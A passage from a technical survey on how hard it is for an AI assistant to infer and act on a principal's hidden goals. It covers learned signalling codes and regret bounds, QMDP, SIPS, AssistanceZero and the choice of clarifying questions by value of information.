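If the principal's signalling rule is fixed, the assistant can easily find its best response in this one-round game. For each signal, it lists the goals for which the principal would send that signal, weights them by probability, and picks the response with the highest average reward. With 1,000 goals and 1,000 packages, this means adding up a million numbers. (In a task with many steps, planning for a fixed principal can still be PSPACE-complete.) If the assistant's response to each signal is fixed instead, the principal can just as easily try every signal for the current goal and send the best one.

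The hardness thus comes from choosing both halves of the code together, and the players can't always avoid it by taking turns to improve. Suppose the principal presses the first button for trips 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the second for trips 1 and 6, and the assistant responds with packages {2,3,4,5} and {1,2,3}. This code works for five of the six trips. No other package would do better for either button, and the principal can't get a suitable package for trip 6 by pressing the other button. Both players would have to change to reach the code that works for all six trips.

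The difficulty also depends on signals being scarce. With two buttons, a principal who could press twice without penalty could send four messages, enough to name any of the three packages. A principal who can freely say what they want doesn't face this coding problem. The problem matters when messages are short or penalized, or when the signals are actions with consequences of their own.

### Learning a code together

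Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also study players who start without a code and must develop one over $T$ rounds. The goal may change from round to round, but the sequence of goals is fixed before play begins. After each round the assistant sees the reward but not the goal, so it can't tell what another response would have earned.

They measure success by assistance regret. Let $G_T$ be the total reward the players earn over the $T$ rounds. Let $B_T$ be the most they could have earned, given the goals that came up, by keeping to one signalling rule and one response rule throughout. For a share $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the regret is

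$$\alpha B_T - G_T.$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average reward per round eventually reaches at least a share $\alpha$ of the best single code's average.

Unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time learners can achieve this for any $\alpha$ above $1 - 1/e$ with a regret bound polynomial in the size of the game. RP is the class of yes/no problems with efficient randomised algorithms that never wrongly answer "yes" and that detect a true "yes" with at least some fixed probability. The proof turns successful learners into such an algorithm for maximum coverage. The algorithm draws goals at random, lets the players learn until their average regret is small, and checks every code they used. If some $k$ sets cover everything, with at least some fixed probability one of these codes covers more than is possible in a "no" case.

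Some efficient learners reach $1 - 1/e$, even though the number of possible codes is vast. With 100 goals, ten signals and 1,000 responses, there are $10^{130}$ pairs of policies. The algorithm represents the assistant's policy as a set of pairs, each matching one signal with one response. The principal will use the best pair for the current goal, so the set's value is the reward from that pair. This value is submodular, meaning that an extra pair adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. In the travel example, package {1,2,3} satisfies three goals on its own but adds only one after {2,3,4,5}.

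The algorithm gives each signal a set of weights over the possible responses, adjusts the weights as goals come in, and uses them to choose a response for each signal at random. This random choice can lose up to $1/e$ of the value. Suppose that for each of ten signals, the responses that suit a certain goal have a total weight of 1/10. These weights add up to 1, which in the optimisation means the goal is fully satisfied. But if the ten choices are independent, the chance that at least one suits the goal is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

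This would be enough if one program controlled both players. In the actual game, the principal sees all the goals, so the principal runs the joint algorithm and follows its signalling rule. The assistant learns by trial and error which response goes with each signal. It has to relearn when the code changes, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a version of the algorithm that changes the code only about $\sqrt{T}$ times, up to logarithmic factors. Existing methods for following a target that changes $p$ times have a regret of order $\sqrt{Tp}$. Setting $p = \sqrt{T}$ gives a regret of order $T^{3/4}$. With $M_H$ signals and $M_A$ responses, the full bound is of order

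$$M_H^{5/4} M_A^{3/4}\, T^{3/4} \log(M_A T) + M_A M_H \sqrt{T}.$$

The assistant needs to know only its own list of responses, the signals it receives and the rewards.

A second pair of algorithms reduces the regret to order $\sqrt{T}$, again up to logarithmic factors, but the players must agree in advance on a random sequence of signals that means "the code is about to change" and on a way to spell out any new code as a sequence of signals. With ten possible signals, 1,000 possible responses and a million rounds, the warning is 12 signals long, the new code takes 30, and the chance that the warning ever appears by accident is at most one in a million. No method can improve on the $\sqrt{T}$ rate by more than logarithmic factors, and it is not known whether players can achieve it without a prior agreement.

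The guarantees become informative only after many rounds. In the travel example, with the hidden constants set to one, the $T^{3/4}$ bound is no better than earning nothing until after more than a billion rounds, and the $\sqrt{T}$ bound becomes informative after about four million. Actual performance may be much better than these bounds, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the bounds' dependence on the number of actions may be loose. The theorems also require the principal to run a demanding optimisation algorithm and follow its instructions in every round, which is a bigger limitation for human principals. They cover only single exchanges, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the cases of long interactions with one goal and of assistants with private information.

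### When goals depend on earlier rounds

The positive results also require that the goals don't depend on what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if an adversary can choose each goal after seeing the previous rounds, the players' regret can grow in proportion to $T$.

Suppose there are three goals and two signals, and the players earn 1 if the assistant names the goal correctly. In hindsight, a fixed code that ignores the rarest goal would have been right at least two thirds of the time. But in every round the adversary can pick a goal that the players will get right with probability at most one half. To do better than that on two of the goals, the players need a separate signal for each, which the assistant interprets as that goal more than half the time. Neither signal can then lead to the third goal more than half the time. Changing the code at random makes the players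 less predictable, but it also causes misunderstandings because they choose independently in each round. On average, they therefore earn at least $\tfrac23 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac16$ less per round than the best fixed code would have earned.

This calculation compares the players with the full value of the best code. In larger games, they still fall short when the standard is only 63% of that value. With $N$ goals and $N-1$ signals, the best code is right at least $(N-1)/N$ of the time, so the same argument gives an average loss of at least $0.632\,(N-1)/N - 0.5$ per round. This bound is positive from five goals onwards and approaches 0.13 as the number of goals grows.

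A real principal's goals often depend on earlier rounds too. For example, someone who has just spent a week by the sea may want mountains next. This dependence is much milder than that of an adversary who picks whichever goal the current code handles worst, but the guarantees for fixed sequences still don't cover it.

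## What do practical approximations lose?

No efficient method finds the best help in every case, so people who build assistants use fast methods that have no worst-case guarantee, or have one only for a narrow class of tasks. These methods save time by ignoring later uncertainty, tracking only a few possible goals, learning to search instead of searching exhaustively, or limiting how far the assistant and the principal reason about each other.

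### Assuming that the goal will soon be clear

An optimal plan for a hidden goal has to allow for every belief the assistant might hold later. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a shortcut called QMDP. The assistant first solves one ordinary MDP for each goal, as if it knew that goal. Let $Q_g(x,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $x$ and then acting optimally for goal $g$, and let $b(g)$ be the current probability of $g$. The assistant picks the action with the highest

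$$Q(b,a) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x,a).$$

For eight folders, this means solving eight MDPs and taking a weighted average. Every term assumes the assistant will know the goal from the next step on, so the formula can overestimate what the assistant will achieve but never underestimate it. Fern and colleagues' assistants relied on the same assumption. Roboticists often call the method hindsight optimization.

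Suppose a principal wants one of two hotels, each with probability one half. Booking the right one is worth 1 and booking the wrong one is worth 0. The assistant can also ask which hotel the principal wants, with a penalty of 0.10, or wait a step, with a penalty of 0.05. Booking now is worth 0.50, and asking first is worth 0.90. QMDP values waiting at 0.95 because it assumes that the goal will be clear afterwards whatever the assistant does, so the assistant waits. If the principal does nothing during that step, the probabilities and the three estimates stay the same, and the assistant waits again. After 20 steps, the penalties total 1, the value of the right booking.

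An assistant using QMDP can still ask questions. If waiting reduced the reward by 0.15, the assistant would ask, but only because asking would then reduce the reward less than any other way of delaying.

Waiting is a good choice if the principal is likely to reveal the goal anyway. Suppose the principal's action reveals the goal with probability $q$ at each step. Waiting then takes $1/q$ steps on average and is worth $1 - 0.05/q$, which is better than asking if $q$ is above one half. If $q$ is 0.2, waiting is worth only 0.75, which is 0.15 less than asking.

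*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) used QMDP in a setting where information keeps arriving. A person steers a robot arm towards an object with joysticks, and the assistant adds its own movements. A longer paper, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), explains that to seek information, the assistant would have to push the arm to where the person's next movement would be most revealing. Earlier research suggests that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers. QMDP also takes little computation, so the assistant can respond 50 times a second.

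The usual alternative to QMDP was an assistant that predicted the person's goal and helped only once it was confident in the prediction. In a task where participants used the arm to pick up a bite of food, this kind of assistant took 29.4 seconds on average to start helping and helped for only 31% of the time. With QMDP, the assistant can move towards all the bites while it is still unsure which one the person wants.

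In the 2015 study, ten participants picked up objects faster and with less joystick input when the assistant used hindsight optimization than when it predicted a single goal. Yet they leaned towards the single-goal assistant, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (preferred single-goal) to 7 (preferred hindsight optimization), where 4 was neutral. The difference was not statistically significant, but participants who preferred the single-goal assistant often steered against the hindsight one. In the harder feeding task, participants preferred hindsight optimization. Some of the loss in the first task may therefore have come from the reward function, which didn't fully capture how people wanted the arm to move.

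An assistant can account for its uncertainty at later steps, but this takes more computation. In *POMCoP*, Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez built computer-controlled partners for cooperative games. These partners plan over their own future beliefs, so they can choose an action because it will reveal what the human player intends.

### Following a few hypotheses

QMDP needs a full solution to the planning problem for every goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by assuming that the principal doesn't solve the whole problem either. Its method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), models a principal who plans ahead for a while, carries out a promising partial plan, and then plans again.

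The amount of thinking varies at random. With the settings used in the main experiments, the modelled principal examines 38 possible states on average before acting. At each point in the search, the next state to examine is $s$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{c(s) + h(s,g)}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $c(s)$ is the cost of reaching $s$, $h(s,g)$ is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and $\gamma$ sets how random the search is.

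SIPS uses a set of samples called particles, each pairing a possible goal with a plan the principal might be following. When the principal acts, particles that predicted a different action lose weight. The assistant extends a particle's plan only when the plan runs out or the principal reaches a state the plan didn't cover, which saves most of the computation. Occasionally, the assistant drops unlikely particles and copies likely ones. An optional step proposes goals close to the principal's current position, so that a goal the assistant dropped too early can return.

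This model can recognise a goal that the principal has just made unreachable. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed participants an animated figure in a maze with three gems. The figure used its key on the first of the doors in front of a red gem before collecting the two more keys it needed. Participants correctly inferred that it wanted the red gem, as did an extended version of SIPS that also allows for slips and confused goals. The standard model of random errors, which assumes that the figure plans perfectly apart from occasional wrong steps, shifted towards inferring that it wanted a yellow gem, because that was the only one still reachable without a key.

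Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a complete policy for every goal in advance. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions, and its average computing time per step in 2020.

| Task | Goals | SIPS | Time | Full policies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 2.55 s | 92% | 0.16 s |
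| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 0.86 s | 33% | 154 s |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 91% | 4.15 s | 56% | 63.6 s |
| Attacks on servers | 20 | 87% | 28.0 s | 5% | 1,069 s |

The taxi world has only 125 states, so computing full policies was feasible there, and it was faster and more accurate than SIPS. In the maze and server tasks, computing full policies reached its limit before converging and did no better than guessing, so SIPS was much more accurate.

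Some of the test behaviour came from the same model of planning that SIPS assumes. When the simulated principals in the spelling task used a cruder estimate of distance instead, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. Such erratic behaviour is hard for anyone to interpret, which probably explains part of the drop. With behaviour from five real people, accuracy was 79% in the maze and 73% in the spelling task.

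The experiments used ten particles per goal, so the true goal was practically certain to be among them at the start. A principal with 20 yes/no wishes has about a million possible goals, so the same ratio would require more than ten million particles. An assistant that drew 10,000 of these goals at random would miss the true one about 99% of the time.

If a goal is missing from the sample, Bayes' rule can't raise its probability, and the remaining goals look more likely than they are. Suppose three goals are equally likely in advance, and the observed actions have probability 0.01 under the first, 0.0001 under the second and 0.9 under the third. The first goal's true probability is about 1%, but an assistant that never proposed the third goal will give the first 99%. If the actions are improbable under every goal in the sample, a goal may be missing, but any long record of noisy actions is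 improbable too.

One remedy is to generate new candidate goals from the principal's behaviour. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, propose goals that often go with the subgoals a person has already achieved, then discard those that would make the person's actions irrational. They tested this model on a task where participants guessed which word someone was spelling with blocks. It was about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of words, with a fraction of the computation. Misleading clues could cause it to guess wrong, as they did participants.

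### Learning to search

There can be too many possible goals for even a good sample to cover. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the house plan, which is one of about $10^{400}$ possible plans. The two share a reward, gaining 1 for each block they correctly place or remove and losing 1 for each mistake.

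The assistant uses a neural network to estimate the probability of each of ten block types (including air) at each of the building area's 1,100 positions, instead of listing the possible plans. These 11,000 probabilities are enough to estimate the immediate reward for placing a block, because that reward depends only on what belongs in that position.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go through self-play, combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and the board position, but an assistant doesn't know the person's goal or what they will do next. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the network to predict both, as well as to suggest actions and estimate their long-term value. To evaluate an action, the search simulates it, samples a human response from the network's predictions, and estimates the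 reward. The network then updates its predictions based on that response, and the search continues. Unlike QMDP, this search can account for what the assistant will learn later.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tested AssistanceZero with a simulated person who had learned to build by imitating human players. The simulated person took 200 building actions without help and 158 with AssistanceZero, which built 27% of the house. The best version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, built only 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO struggled because it had to learn to predict the goal and act on that prediction at the same time, from very noisy rewards. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

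Turning off the search after training made no difference to AssistanceZero's performance. The search had helped to train the network, which could then choose good actions directly.

Two other assistants learned by imitation. One predicted what the person would do next and acted only when it was confident, like a program that autocompletes code. The other started from the same network and learned to copy an expert human assistant. With a more realistic simulated person, who took 245 actions when working alone, these assistants reduced that number by only about five and built 2% to 3% of the house. AssistanceZero reduced it by about 65 and built 26%. But the assistant that copied the expert had only nine recorded building sessions to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show how well imitation would work with plentiful data.

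In a study, 16 people each built the same house four times in a random order: alone, with the assistant that copied the expert, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. They rated the copying assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections: after a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

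These results depend on the simulated person used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of people with real players. The models that simply maximised the reward built far too fast, completing about 80% of a house in three minutes, when real people had completed 25%. The models that imitated people chose more realistic actions but built too slowly, perhaps because small errors accumulated. The best models combined imitation with search and closely matched people's speed. Assistants trained with these combined models also worked best with the other simulated people, while assistants trained with reward-maximising models did worst.

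AssistanceZero has no guarantee like the $1-1/e$ one that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved for repeated assistance games. The entropy bound on misses doesn't apply either, because someone has to remove a misplaced block.

### Stopping after one round of mutual reasoning

In these methods, the principal doesn't try to signal to the assistant. The method in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, called pragmatic-pedagogic best response, allows for signals but limits how far the players reason about each other. It starts with a principal who acts as if alone and works out how a simple assistant would interpret that principal's actions. It then works out how a principal who expects this interpretation would act. The real assistant assumes its principal acts this way.

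Stopping here is enough in an action-separable game, where every goal has its own signal. The algorithm checks whether a game is action-separable and returns "False" if it isn't. This check is an advantage over QMDP and SIPS, which give no warning when their assumptions fail, but the algorithm still leaves the assistant without a strategy in most large tasks. The building game, for example, has over 20,000 actions but $10^{400}$ goals, so most goals can't have their own signal.

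The algorithm checks the game but not the principal. Recall the two players who each add one block, where shape A needs both blocks at the side and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. If A has a probability of 0.2, the average rewards are:

| | Principal signals | Principal acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant expects signals | 2.0 | 1.2 |
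| Assistant expects no signals | 1.6 | 1.6 |

An assistant that expects no signals always builds B, which is right 80% of the time. One that expects signals takes a first block at the side to mean that the principal wants A. But a principal who wants B and acts as if alone starts at the side half the time, and the assistant then spoils the shape. Expecting signals therefore does better only if the principal signals more than half the time.

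*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* defends this assistant by arguing that it gives the principal more control, whether or not the model of the principal is accurate. A principal who wants A can always get it from this assistant and never from the other. But the table shows that this control can make things worse for principals who want B and don't know about the signals.

The guarantee also assumes that the principal chooses perfectly. If A has a probability of only 1%, and the simple assistant in the calculation chooses fairly randomly (with a temperature of 1), a principal who wants B gains only about 0.017 by starting on top instead of at the side. Despite this small gain, such a principal would have to start on top at least 98 times as often as at the side for a block at the side to make A the more likely shape. The paper tests the method only by calculation, on this two-shape example,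 so it does not show whether people would signal this way.

### Which losses have researchers measured?

Researchers have directly measured what an assistant loses when its model of the principal is wrong. The SIPS and AssistanceZero experiments each paired a method with principals it wasn't designed for, and performance usually fell.

The total value lost is harder to measure because that requires knowing the best achievable result. In small tasks, more computation at least gives a lower limit on the loss. In Fern and colleagues' simulated grid of rooms, for example, looking further ahead gained eight percentage points, so the simpler rule lost at least that much. Nobody knows the best achievable result in the building game, and the human expert is only a point of comparison.

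The loss from never seeking information has been shown mostly by argument rather than experiment. The hotel example proves that the loss can be large, but the assistant couldn't ask questions in the experiments with robot arms, SIPS and AssistanceZero. Javdani and colleagues cite work from another area of robotics in which hindsight optimization did about as well as methods that seek information, but information was easy to get there too.

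There is also little evidence on how much an assistant loses by overlooking goals. In the SIPS experiments, the true goal was always on the list. AssistanceZero helped build houses it hadn't seen in training, but they came from the same collection as the training houses. Its network gives every block type a nonzero probability, so it never rules out a plan completely, though it may give an unusual plan an extremely low probability.

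These losses can also compound. Suppose the assistant with three possible goals has overlooked the true one and is 99% sure of another. If a right action is worth 1 and asking a question subtracts 0.10, as in the hotel example, acting appears to be worth 0.99 and asking only 0.90. The assistant will then act without asking, even if it correctly calculates the value of information from its own beliefs. Its chance of being right is about 1%, and an open question about what the principal wants would probably have revealed the missing goal.

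## How hard is it to choose the right question to ask?

An assistant that can ask questions may avoid the hard problems of inferring wishes from past behaviour. Asking about each of 20 yes/no wishes takes almost no computation, but few people would answer 20 questions to book a trip. To ask fewer questions, the assistant has to choose them well, and finding the best few can be NP-hard or worse.

### How few questions are enough?

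As with refused packages, identifying one of $n$ wish lists takes at least $\log_2 n$ yes/no answers in the worst case, so identifying $k$ independent wishes takes at least $k$ answers, whichever questions we ask. If all the lists are equally likely, the average number of answers is also at least $k$.

The average number of questions can be lower when wishes are predictable, but it must still be at least the entropy of the distribution over lists, the same quantity that limits the misses of Fern and colleagues' helper. If each of 20 wishes has a 90% chance of going the usual way, the entropy is only about 9.4 bits. Questions that cover several wishes at once take advantage of this. "Do you want the usual thing for all of the first six?" gets a "yes" 53% of the time, which settles all six.

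Planning is hard because a real assistant can ask only a limited set of questions that people can understand and answer. If it could ask any yes/no question, David Huffman's 1952 method for designing codes would find a plan that averages less than one question more than the entropy, in time roughly proportional to the number of lists. But many of the questions in that plan would be useless in practice, such as "Is your list one of these 524,288?"

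A plan for asking questions is a decision tree. Each branching point is a question, each branch is an answer, and each endpoint is the one wish list that fits all the answers leading to it. Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019), in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation*, start from a table that gives the probability $p_h$ of every list $h$ and the answer it implies to every available question. The goal is to find the tree $T$ with the smallest average number of questions,

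$$C(T) = \sum_h p_h\, d_T(h),$$

where $d_T(h)$ is the number of questions the assistant asks before it identifies $h$. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the best tree is NP-hard. The table already lists every wish list, so the difficulty doesn't come from having $2^k$ of them.

### Splitting the remaining lists evenly

A simple greedy method is to ask whichever question divides the remaining probability most evenly. This is optimal when there are 20 independent, evenly balanced wishes and a direct question about each, but it can choose poorly from other menus of questions.

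Suppose a principal has a 94% chance of wanting the usual trip and a 1% chance of wanting each of six exceptions. The assistant can ask about any single exception, or whether the principal wants one of the exceptions in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {2,3,4,5}. The greedy method starts with {2,3,4,5}, because that group has the most probability. If the answer is "no", the method needs two more questions to rule out exceptions 1 and 6, for a total of three. Asking about {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} and getting "no" to both would confirm the usual trip in two.

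To confirm a likely wish, the assistant must rule out all the alternatives with as few questions as possible. This is the Set Cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element. According to Li and colleagues, a reduction from Set Cover shows that it is NP-hard to guarantee that the average number of questions is within a given factor of the minimum if that factor grows more slowly than $\log n$. The greedy method achieves a factor of order $\log n$ if the assistant first raises any extremely small probabilities, so no efficient method can do much better than the greedy one in general.

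The construction doesn't work when all the lists are equally likely, because it needs one list to be much more likely than the others. For equal probabilities, researchers have proved NP-hardness only for factors below 4. Li and colleagues also improved the guarantee for the greedy method. If the best tree averages $C$ questions, the greedy tree averages at most

$$\frac{6\log_2 n}{\log_2 C}$$

times as many. For 1,048,576 lists, the factor is about 28 if the best tree averages 20 questions, and 12 if it averages 1,024. The guarantee is therefore strongest when even the best plan is long.

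A slower algorithm builds on this result by running the greedy method first. If the resulting tree is long, the algorithm keeps it, because the greedy method is then within a constant factor of the best. If the tree is short, the best tree must be short too, so the algorithm searches exhaustively for the best way to begin and then repeats the process on the remaining lists. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, this comes within a factor of $9.01/\alpha$ of the best average and takes about $2^{n^\alpha}$ time, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

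Li and colleagues conclude that with equal probabilities, it isn't NP-hard to guarantee a factor that grows with $n$, however slowly. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now known to be false, but a weaker assumption is enough. If such a guarantee were NP-hard, 3-SAT would reduce to it, and their algorithm would then solve 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$. Their conclusion therefore holds as long as no algorithm for 3-SAT is that fast. The algorithms that refuted the hypothesis are much slower. Fortnow points out that a running time of $2^{n^{o(1)}}$ would give subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP, and that OpenAI's result isn't close to that running time.

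The conclusion therefore still holds under a weaker assumption that is still plausible. But it doesn't provide a fast method. Li and colleagues compare the problem to factoring large numbers, which has subexponential algorithms but no known polynomial-time one.

These guarantees also assume that the principal always answers correctly. If the principal sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant can repeat its questions. When each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, asking three times and taking the majority reduces this to 2.8%. Li and colleagues show that with enough repetition, the greedy method needs at most of order $\log n \log\log n$ times as many questions as the best plan would need with perfect answers. Repetition helps this much only if the mistakes are independent, and a principal who has misunderstood the question will probably give the same wrong answer every time.

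### Questions that change the decision

The assistant usually doesn't need to identify the whole wish list to choose a good booking. If only three packages are on sale, two well-chosen questions may be enough to find the best one, even for a principal with 20 wishes.

The value of information measures how much an answer is expected to improve the decision. Let $U(d)$ be the value of booking $d$ to the principal, and let $P(a)$ be the probability that the principal gives answer $a$ to question $q$. Then

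$$\mathrm{VOI}(q) = \sum_a P(a)\max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d)\mid a] - \max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d)].$$

The first term is the average value of the best booking after hearing the answer, and the second is the value of the best booking without it. The assistant should ask a single question before booking if that question's value of information exceeds the penalty for asking.

Suppose the principal is equally likely to prefer blue or grey seats, but every available train has the same seat colour. Asking about colour would provide 1 bit of information, the most that a yes/no answer can provide. The question still has zero value, because the assistant would make the same booking either way.

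Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the principal will need to cancel and get a refund, and the principal already knows whether they will. Asking about this yields only 0.47 bits on average, so an assistant that always picked the question with the most evenly split answers would ask about seat colour first. But a refundable ticket is worth 0.8 whether or not the principal cancels, while a non-refundable one is worth 1 if the trip goes ahead and −2 if it doesn't. Without asking, the assistant should book the refundable ticket, because the non-refundable one is worth only 0.7 on average. If it asks, it can book the non-refundable ticket 90% of the time, which raises the average value to 0.98. The question is therefore worth 0.18, more than the penalty of 0.10 in the earlier hotel example.

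The value of information depends on the assistant's probabilities. If the chance of cancelling were 1%, the question would be worth only 0.028, and the assistant should book the non-refundable ticket without asking. Methods based on minimax regret don't need probabilities because they choose questions that reduce the worst possible loss.

### When one answer is useless without another

Asking the question with the highest immediate value can fail badly. Suppose the principal has two meetings, each equally likely to be north or south of a river. The principal wants the hotel by the bridge if the meetings are on opposite sides, and a quieter hotel if both are on the same side. The right hotel is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and each question has a penalty of 0.10.

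Booking immediately is worth 0.50. If the assistant learns where only one meeting is, the two hotels are still equally likely to be right. Each question therefore has no value on its own, and an assistant that looks only one question ahead will never ask. But asking both questions guarantees the right hotel, for a total value of 0.80.

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identify a condition that rules out such cases. An objective is adaptive submodular if the expected gain from a question never increases as the assistant learns more answers. If asking another question also never lowers the objective on average, the greedy method achieves at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of what the best plan with the same number of questions would achieve.

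The total probability of the wish lists that the assistant has ruled out satisfies this condition. Suppose the remaining lists that imply "yes" had a total probability of $a$ at the start, and those that imply "no" had a total of $b$. The answer is "yes" with probability $a/(a+b)$, which rules out $b$, and otherwise it rules out $a$. The expected gain is therefore

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

which can only shrink as other answers remove lists from either group.

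From this, Golovin and Krause derive another guarantee for the greedy method. If $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely list, the average number of questions is at most $(\ln(1/p_{\min})+1)^2$ times the smallest possible average. For 1,048,576 equally likely lists, this factor is about 221, much weaker than the factor of 28 from Li and colleagues. Their proof, however, is easier to extend, for example to questions that take different amounts of effort to answer.

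The value of the final booking doesn't satisfy the condition, as the river example shows. Golovin and Krause prove that, under standard complexity assumptions, an efficient method can guarantee almost nothing in general for objectives that don't satisfy it. With $E$ available questions, no efficient method can always come within a factor of $E^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the best achievable value, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

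Decision-region methods replace the value of the booking with a substitute that does satisfy the condition. They group wish lists into regions by which booking is best. Golovin, Krause and Debajyoti Ray proposed one such method in 2010. It links every pair of lists in different regions and weights each link by the product of the two lists' probabilities. An answer cuts a link if it rules out either list. The assistant asks the question expected to cut the most weight, and stops when the remaining lists all lie in one region.

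In the river example, there are four equally likely combinations of meeting places and four links between the regions. Either question cuts three of the four links, so it counts as progress even though its value of information is zero, and the assistant asks one question and then the other. With the refundable ticket, the links have a total weight of 0.09. The question about cancelling cuts all of that weight, while the one about seat colour cuts 0.0675, so the assistant asks about cancelling and then stops.

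But this method keeps asking until it is certain of the best booking, even when resolving the remaining doubt isn't worth the bother of another question. It also assumes that each list belongs to only one region, although several bookings may suit a principal equally well. Shervin Javdani and colleagues extended the approach to overlapping regions in 2014, but the computation grows quickly with the number of regions that can share a list.

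### Computing what the answers are worth

To plan several questions at once, the assistant must consider many combinations of answers. Krause and Guestrin (2014) show in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that the difficulty depends on how the unknown quantities influence one another.

Choosing the best questions is tractable when the principal's wishes form a chain. Suppose that on each day of a 30-day trip the principal will want either to rest or to go sightseeing, and each day's wish depends directly only on the previous day's. The assistant can ask in advance about five of the days, choosing each question based on earlier answers. There are more than $10^{44}$ possible plans for asking these questions, but Krause and Guestrin's algorithm finds the best one with roughly 900,000 evaluations of the reward. The algorithm works because knowing the wish for day 10, for example,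 makes the wishes before it independent of the wishes after it. The assistant can then plan its questions for the two stretches separately, once it has decided how to divide the remaining questions between them.

The problem is much harder for other simple structures. In a Naive Bayes model, one hidden variable influences many observations that are otherwise independent. For example, whether a trip is for business or pleasure might affect the principal's answers to 40 different questions. Inferring the purpose from a set of answers only takes some multiplication. But computing the value of asking a given set of questions is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Krause and Guestrin also prove that no efficient method can approximate this value within any factor, unless P = NP.

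This second result is less discouraging than it sounds, because it concerns relative error. An assistant deciding whether some questions are worth a penalty of 0.10 can tolerate a small absolute error. It can draw random sets of answers from the model, find the best booking for each set, and average the results. If bookings are worth between 0 and 1, about 26,500 samples are enough to estimate the average value to within 0.01 with 99% probability. Sampling can't reliably tell which questions are more valuable when their values are all tiny, but the assistant shouldn't ask those questions.

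Choosing the best set of questions is even harder. A polytree is a network with no loops, even if we ignore the direction of its arrows. For polytrees, deciding whether any set of questions within a budget achieves a given value is NP$^\text{PP}$-complete. NP$^\text{PP}$ contains problems whose solutions can be guessed and then checked by solving counting problems. Here the guess is a set of questions, and checking it means averaging over the possible answers. The problem is just as hard for two chains that influence each other, such as the daily wishes of two people travelling together. Finding the best questions can therefore be hard even in networks where a principal's goals are easy to infer.

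Krause and Guestrin also compared the greedy method with the optimal one on chains, where they could compute the best plan. One task was to locate the boundaries of certain regions of DNA by asking experts about individual positions. With six questions, the optimal method made 25% fewer classification errors than the greedy one. For choosing when to take temperature readings, the optimal method reduced uncertainty by only a few percent more, and with many readings the two methods chose almost identical times.

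### Agreeing on many objectives

A principal may have objectives that can be met to different degrees, such as comfort, privacy and price. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much $N$ agents, human or artificial, must communicate to agree on $M$ such objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of $D$ possible states of the world. The agents start with different information and may have different prior probabilities. They exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability greater than $1-\delta$.

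The main bounds assume that the agents are honest, update their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule and have unlimited computing power. Even so, in the worst case any method of communicating needs at least of order

$$M N^2 \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits. Nayebi also gives a method that always succeeds after a number of messages of order

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

With one assistant and one principal, $N^2$ is just 4. For 20 objectives and an accuracy of one eighth, the lower bound is on the order of 60 bits, about as many as it takes to state 20 scores to that accuracy. This is the earlier counting bound applied to scores instead of yes/no wishes.

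Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives. But the lower bound grows in proportion to $M$, the number of objectives, so it becomes exponential only if $M$ does. The bound doesn't rule out an assistant learning 200 objectives from one principal.

The size of the world matters more in a narrower result. It covers agents who first work out a common prior and whose beliefs change by a limited amount with each bit they receive. The lower bound is then of order

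$$M N^2\left(D\nu + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\nu$ measures how far apart the original priors are. In an assistance game, both players know the probabilities of the possible goals from the start, so $\nu$ is zero and the term with $D$ disappears. Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that two agents with a common prior can agree on one expected score to within $\varepsilon$ by exchanging on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits, however many states there are.

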